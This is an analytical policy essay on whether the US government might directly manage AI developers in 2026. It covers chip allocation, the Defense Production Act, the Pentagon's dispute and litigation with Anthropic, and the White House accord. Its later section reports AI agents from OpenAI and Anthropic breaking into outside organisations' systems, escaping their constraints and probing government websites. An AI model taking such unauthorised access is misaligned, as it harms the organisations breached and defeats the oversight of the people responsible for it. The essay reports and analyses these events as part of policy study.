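A war or blockade around Taiwan could change this quickly. TSMC makes around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, and most of its factories for them are on the island. In late 2025, Nvidia chips made at its Arizona plant still went to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. An American priority rating has no legal force at a factory in Taiwan and would not help ships pass a blockade.

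A chip shortage might hurt other companies sooner than AI developers. Existing AI data centres would keep running, and a processor can work for several years, so the shortage would slow developers' growth before it reduced their capacity. Companies that needed new chips to finish a radar, a telephone exchange or a car would have to stop production sooner. In the first months, officials would probably spend more time on these companies than on AI.

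Whether rated orders would be enough depends on how much of the remaining supply the government wanted. Suppose factories elsewhere could replace 10% of the chips Taiwan used to send. If defence programmes needed 3%, DO ratings would get it for them, and other customers could bid for the remaining 7%. If they needed 15%, all their orders would have ratings, but there would be too few chips to fill them. The AA-3 rating lost its value this way in 1943. Someone would then have to decide how many chips each programme got, so a long war would probably make allocation necessary.

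The War Production Board faced the same problem with metals. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in 1943, it divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminium among government agencies, including the Army and Navy, and each agency divided its share among its contractors. Companies still owned and ran the mills and factories. They lost the freedom to choose their customers, which is a serious loss for a business but different from having the government choose their research.

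The 2026 war with Iran suggests that an American government would start with something milder still. By April the United States may have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions, according to an analysis cited in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Trump then invoked a part of the Act, with no expiry date, that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government to solve supply problems together. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said he wanted the companies' "collective wisdom". The munitions industry already works mainly for the Pentagon, so it may need less compulsion than chip makers would. Still, even with a weapons shortage during a war, the government did not seize any plants or put its own people in charge of them.

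The government could go further if a company refused. A provision of the Military Selective Service Act, the law behind the military draft, still lets the President take possession of a plant whose owner won't fill certain orders for the armed forces. The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic also arose from a refusal, not a shortage of supplies.

The comparison with steel fails when computing itself is scarce. If no new processors were arriving, officials might turn to those already in American data centres. The Act covers services and facilities as well as materials, so they could place rated orders for computing time. They might also try to allocate it, as in the centralised project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes. The regulation would constrain them to some extent, since it directs officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not to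 take a disproportionate share of any company's civilian business.

An allotment of copper limited how many shells a factory could make, but not what its engineers investigated. Computing time, however, is the main material of AI research, so an official who decided how much each developer could use for training, and for which models, would be setting a large part of the developer's programme. That comes close to direct management, even if the developer kept its shareholders, staff and offices. The government could avoid it by reserving a fixed amount of computing for defence and letting developers compete for the rest. It would have a reason to do more only if it also cared how developers used the rest.

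## Whether secrecy, refusal or loss of control would bring direct management

Even a government with all the chips it needs might want a say in what developers do with theirs. It might fear that a rival state will steal a model, or that a developer will refuse to let the armed forces use its model freely or will lose control of it. In 2026 one developer refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, and AI agents from two developers broke into other organisations' systems.

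### Protecting a model that is on sale

A model's weights are ordinary computer files. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy in about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the copying would take 23 days, and its security staff would have a much better chance of noticing.

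Stolen weights would be useful sooner than what Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. Fuchs could describe a bomb, but the Soviets still had to build plants to make the plutonium. A state with stolen weights would need only enough processors to run the model, far fewer than it takes to train it. But developers replace their best models within a year or so, so a thief would have to keep stealing weights or learn how the developer trains its models. Training methods are hard to guard because employees take them along when they change jobs.

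If companies need the government's help to defend themselves against a determined state, as Aschenbrenner and RAND expect, officials could warn them about specific threats, test their defences or help to vet their staff. Officials could do this without choosing which models a company trains.

The Pentagon already has inspectors of the kind OSRD lacked. Its counterintelligence and security agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic's models for national security users. Anthropic cannot see what officials type into these models and cannot change them or shut them down once they are in use. The Pentagon could therefore use a private company's models in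 secret under ordinary contracts.

The clearance lets Anthropic handle the government's secrets, but it does less to protect the weights of the company's commercial models, because it doesn't make every data centre that runs Claude safe from a foreign intelligence service. Eighteen months is also a long time in an industry that may release several generations of models in that period.

A model sold to the public cannot be kept secret as the uranium project was in 1942. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with ordinary ChatGPT subscribers to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber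 capabilities. Users can still see much of what such a model can do, and rivals can train their own models on its answers.

OpenAI can still keep much secret, including Astra's weights, its training methods and any unreleased models. These resemble the technical details that OSRD could probably have protected if someone had enforced its rules.

Secrecy could lead to direct management in another way. If a government decided that the most capable models were too dangerous to sell at all, investors would have little reason to fund them. The government would be the only customer and would have to pay for the work, and it would probably want to set the programme too. Astra is evidence against this happening soon, because OpenAI found a way to sell a model while holding back its most dangerous uses, although this works only as long as the public version keeps refusing them.

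### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

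That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

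The Pentagon's objection was that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, it is easy to see why a commander would object. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

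Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

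On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos today, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. But the negotiations continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

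Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March in an early decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

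The courts' later decisions also favoured opposite sides. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The difference comes largely from the wording of the two laws, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

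| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What counts | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage, or manipulating a product's design or operation |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

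The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", in words quoted by Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing the opposite, probably by mistake.)

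Under this ruling the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies can still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

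### What the refusal led to

The government responded to Anthropic's refusal by trying to stop doing business with it, which is nearly the opposite of taking it over. The main reason is probably that the Pentagon had many other vendors, as Hegseth said at the February meeting. Groves, by contrast, had told DuPont that no other company could do the plutonium work, so he had to keep asking until it agreed.

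The government's response to Anthropic's next model fits this explanation. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a project to use the model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, senior White House officials were discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with Amodei, less than two months after Trump had said the government would never do business with the company again. Around that time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as a sign that officials did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. It also suggests that they were willing to bargain with a company they had just banned when it had something they wanted.

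The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closer to direct management, but the Act would have been an awkward tool. Its priority powers mostly help a buyer who is waiting in a queue, while the Pentagon had enough access to Claude and wanted different terms. Anthropic could have claimed that its two restrictions were among its usual terms of sale, which even a buyer with a rated order has to meet. The Pentagon could have answered that these terms were negotiable, because Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for military users. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to settle the question.

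How much the Pentagon would have had to order depends on whether the restrictions were in the contract or in the model's training. Anthropic's usage policy was only a contract clause, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it on military systems. If the policy was the only obstacle, an order under the Act would have changed the terms of a sale. But Anthropic also trains its models to decline some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit relied on this. Anthropic can't update a finished model the way other companies update software, and has to train a replacement. If the Pentagon had ordered it to train a Claude without the refusals, the Pentagon would have been telling the company what to build, although the company would still have chosen its other projects, sites and spending.

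The ban on contractors could have harmed Anthropic more than an order under the Act. Some of the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing also work for the Pentagon. If the ban had stopped them from doing any business with Anthropic, the company might have lost the processors it needs to train and run its models. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority for such a broad ban. A government with that authority could put a developer out of business without managing it, and the threat alone might get the government most of what it wanted.

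### The summer's break-ins and the pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. This was the first in a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, according to the Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

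Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an incident during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

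OpenAI stopped valuable work twice in two months, which counts against Aschenbrenner's claim that competition prevents companies from delaying. But it stopped only after its agents had gained access they should not have had, and it decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A company with less money or a closer rival might have decided differently.

Someone who thinks the public should make that decision could ask for the government to have the power to halt training. A regulator could hold that power, just as an aviation authority can ground a type of aircraft without running the airlines. Even the Manhattan District had DuPont operate the reactors, despite the danger of a runaway reaction.

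Direct management would become more likely if developers could no longer stop their own systems, or if officials stopped believing what developers told them about the risk. The government might then want its own people in the data centres. In 2026 the developers could still halt their training runs, and even if officials had taken over those runs, they would have needed the companies' engineers to manage them. The official Trump put in charge of AI in October has no background in the technology industry.

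### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, a few days after OpenAI's wider pause, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. They promised to set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, and independent committees to oversee the teams. They also promised to work with outside auditors, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

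The accord closely resembles the rules for company accounts. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to have internal controls over their accounts, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee on the board. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has the same structure without the penalties, and each company will hire its own auditor.

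Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. "Super intelligence" is the name he prefers for artificial intelligence, and a September order required federal agencies to use it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the force. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic.

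The new body is a task force with a report to write. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend what role the federal government should play. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The charter also asks for better ways to respond to breaches and hacks under "existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) notes. It will not be a research laboratory, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

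Days before his appointment, Clayton had rejected a pause in AI development. In remarks quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he called super intelligence "a national security issue" and compared it to aviation, where the country had promoted both the industry and its safety. The comparison implies more government power than the accord provides, because American airlines cannot fly a new type of airliner until the government certifies it.

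In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office had signed the 2025 agreement with Anthropic. Its contracts and solicitations continued as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Clayton also took charge of the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent head, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026).

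On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to set deadlines for the accord. The companies agreed to hire auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" for the independent committees to meet by the end of January. Anthropic took part even though the Pentagon still classed it as a supply chain risk.

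| Government action in 2026 | What it let the government decide | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause | The terms on which the Pentagon buys AI | Contracting |
| Exclusion of Anthropic | Whose models the Pentagon and its contractors use for its work | Contracting, used as a penalty |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | The terms on which Anthropic must supply, if carried out | Compulsory contracting |
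| White House accord | Nothing binding | Self-regulation |
| Super Intelligence Force | What to recommend | Coordination within the government |

### Early steps or a substitute

None of these actions is direct management, because the government did not choose a developer's research programme or sites, set its security rules, or control its spending. Few of them are even regulation, since nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord.

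These arrangements could still be early steps towards direct management. In October 1941 Roosevelt confined atomic policy to a few officials, and the Army did not take over the last research contracts until 19 months later. The Super Intelligence Force also puts a few senior officials in charge of policy, under an intelligence chief who sees AI as a matter of national security. Within ten weeks of the accord, general promises had become a list of deadlines. Once every developer has a safety team, an auditor and an oversight committee, the government could appoint some of the people in those roles. Cheng and Katzke expect control to grow in roughly this way.

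Trump has also been open to a larger government role. In June he told reporters that a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Such a partnership would give the government a share of the profits but not necessarily any say in the research. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) goes much further, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that it can't be left to oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that people have called for central control in every major technological revolution, always with the same arguments.

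The case against reading the 2026 measures as early steps toward direct management is stronger. Roosevelt's small group already had authority over the uranium research, because OSRD was paying for it, and within about two months Bush was telling the group when the Army should take over. Clayton's task force has no such authority over AI developers, and nobody in the administration has publicly proposed a handover. The task force's charter warns against overregulation. Trump and Clayton mainly want the United States to stay ahead of China. They seem to think private companies are achieving this, and a takeover would risk slowing those companies down.

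The best evidence for this view is the government's response to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into several organisations and probed government websites. If loss of control were going to bring direct management quickly, this was a likely time for it, but the administration asked the companies to police themselves. A worse incident might change its mind, especially if people died or an attack damaged something the armed forces depend on. Officials' obvious next step would then be regulation that left the companies to choose what to build but made the accord's audits and controls compulsory, as Congress did for company accounts after the Enron and WorldCom frauds.
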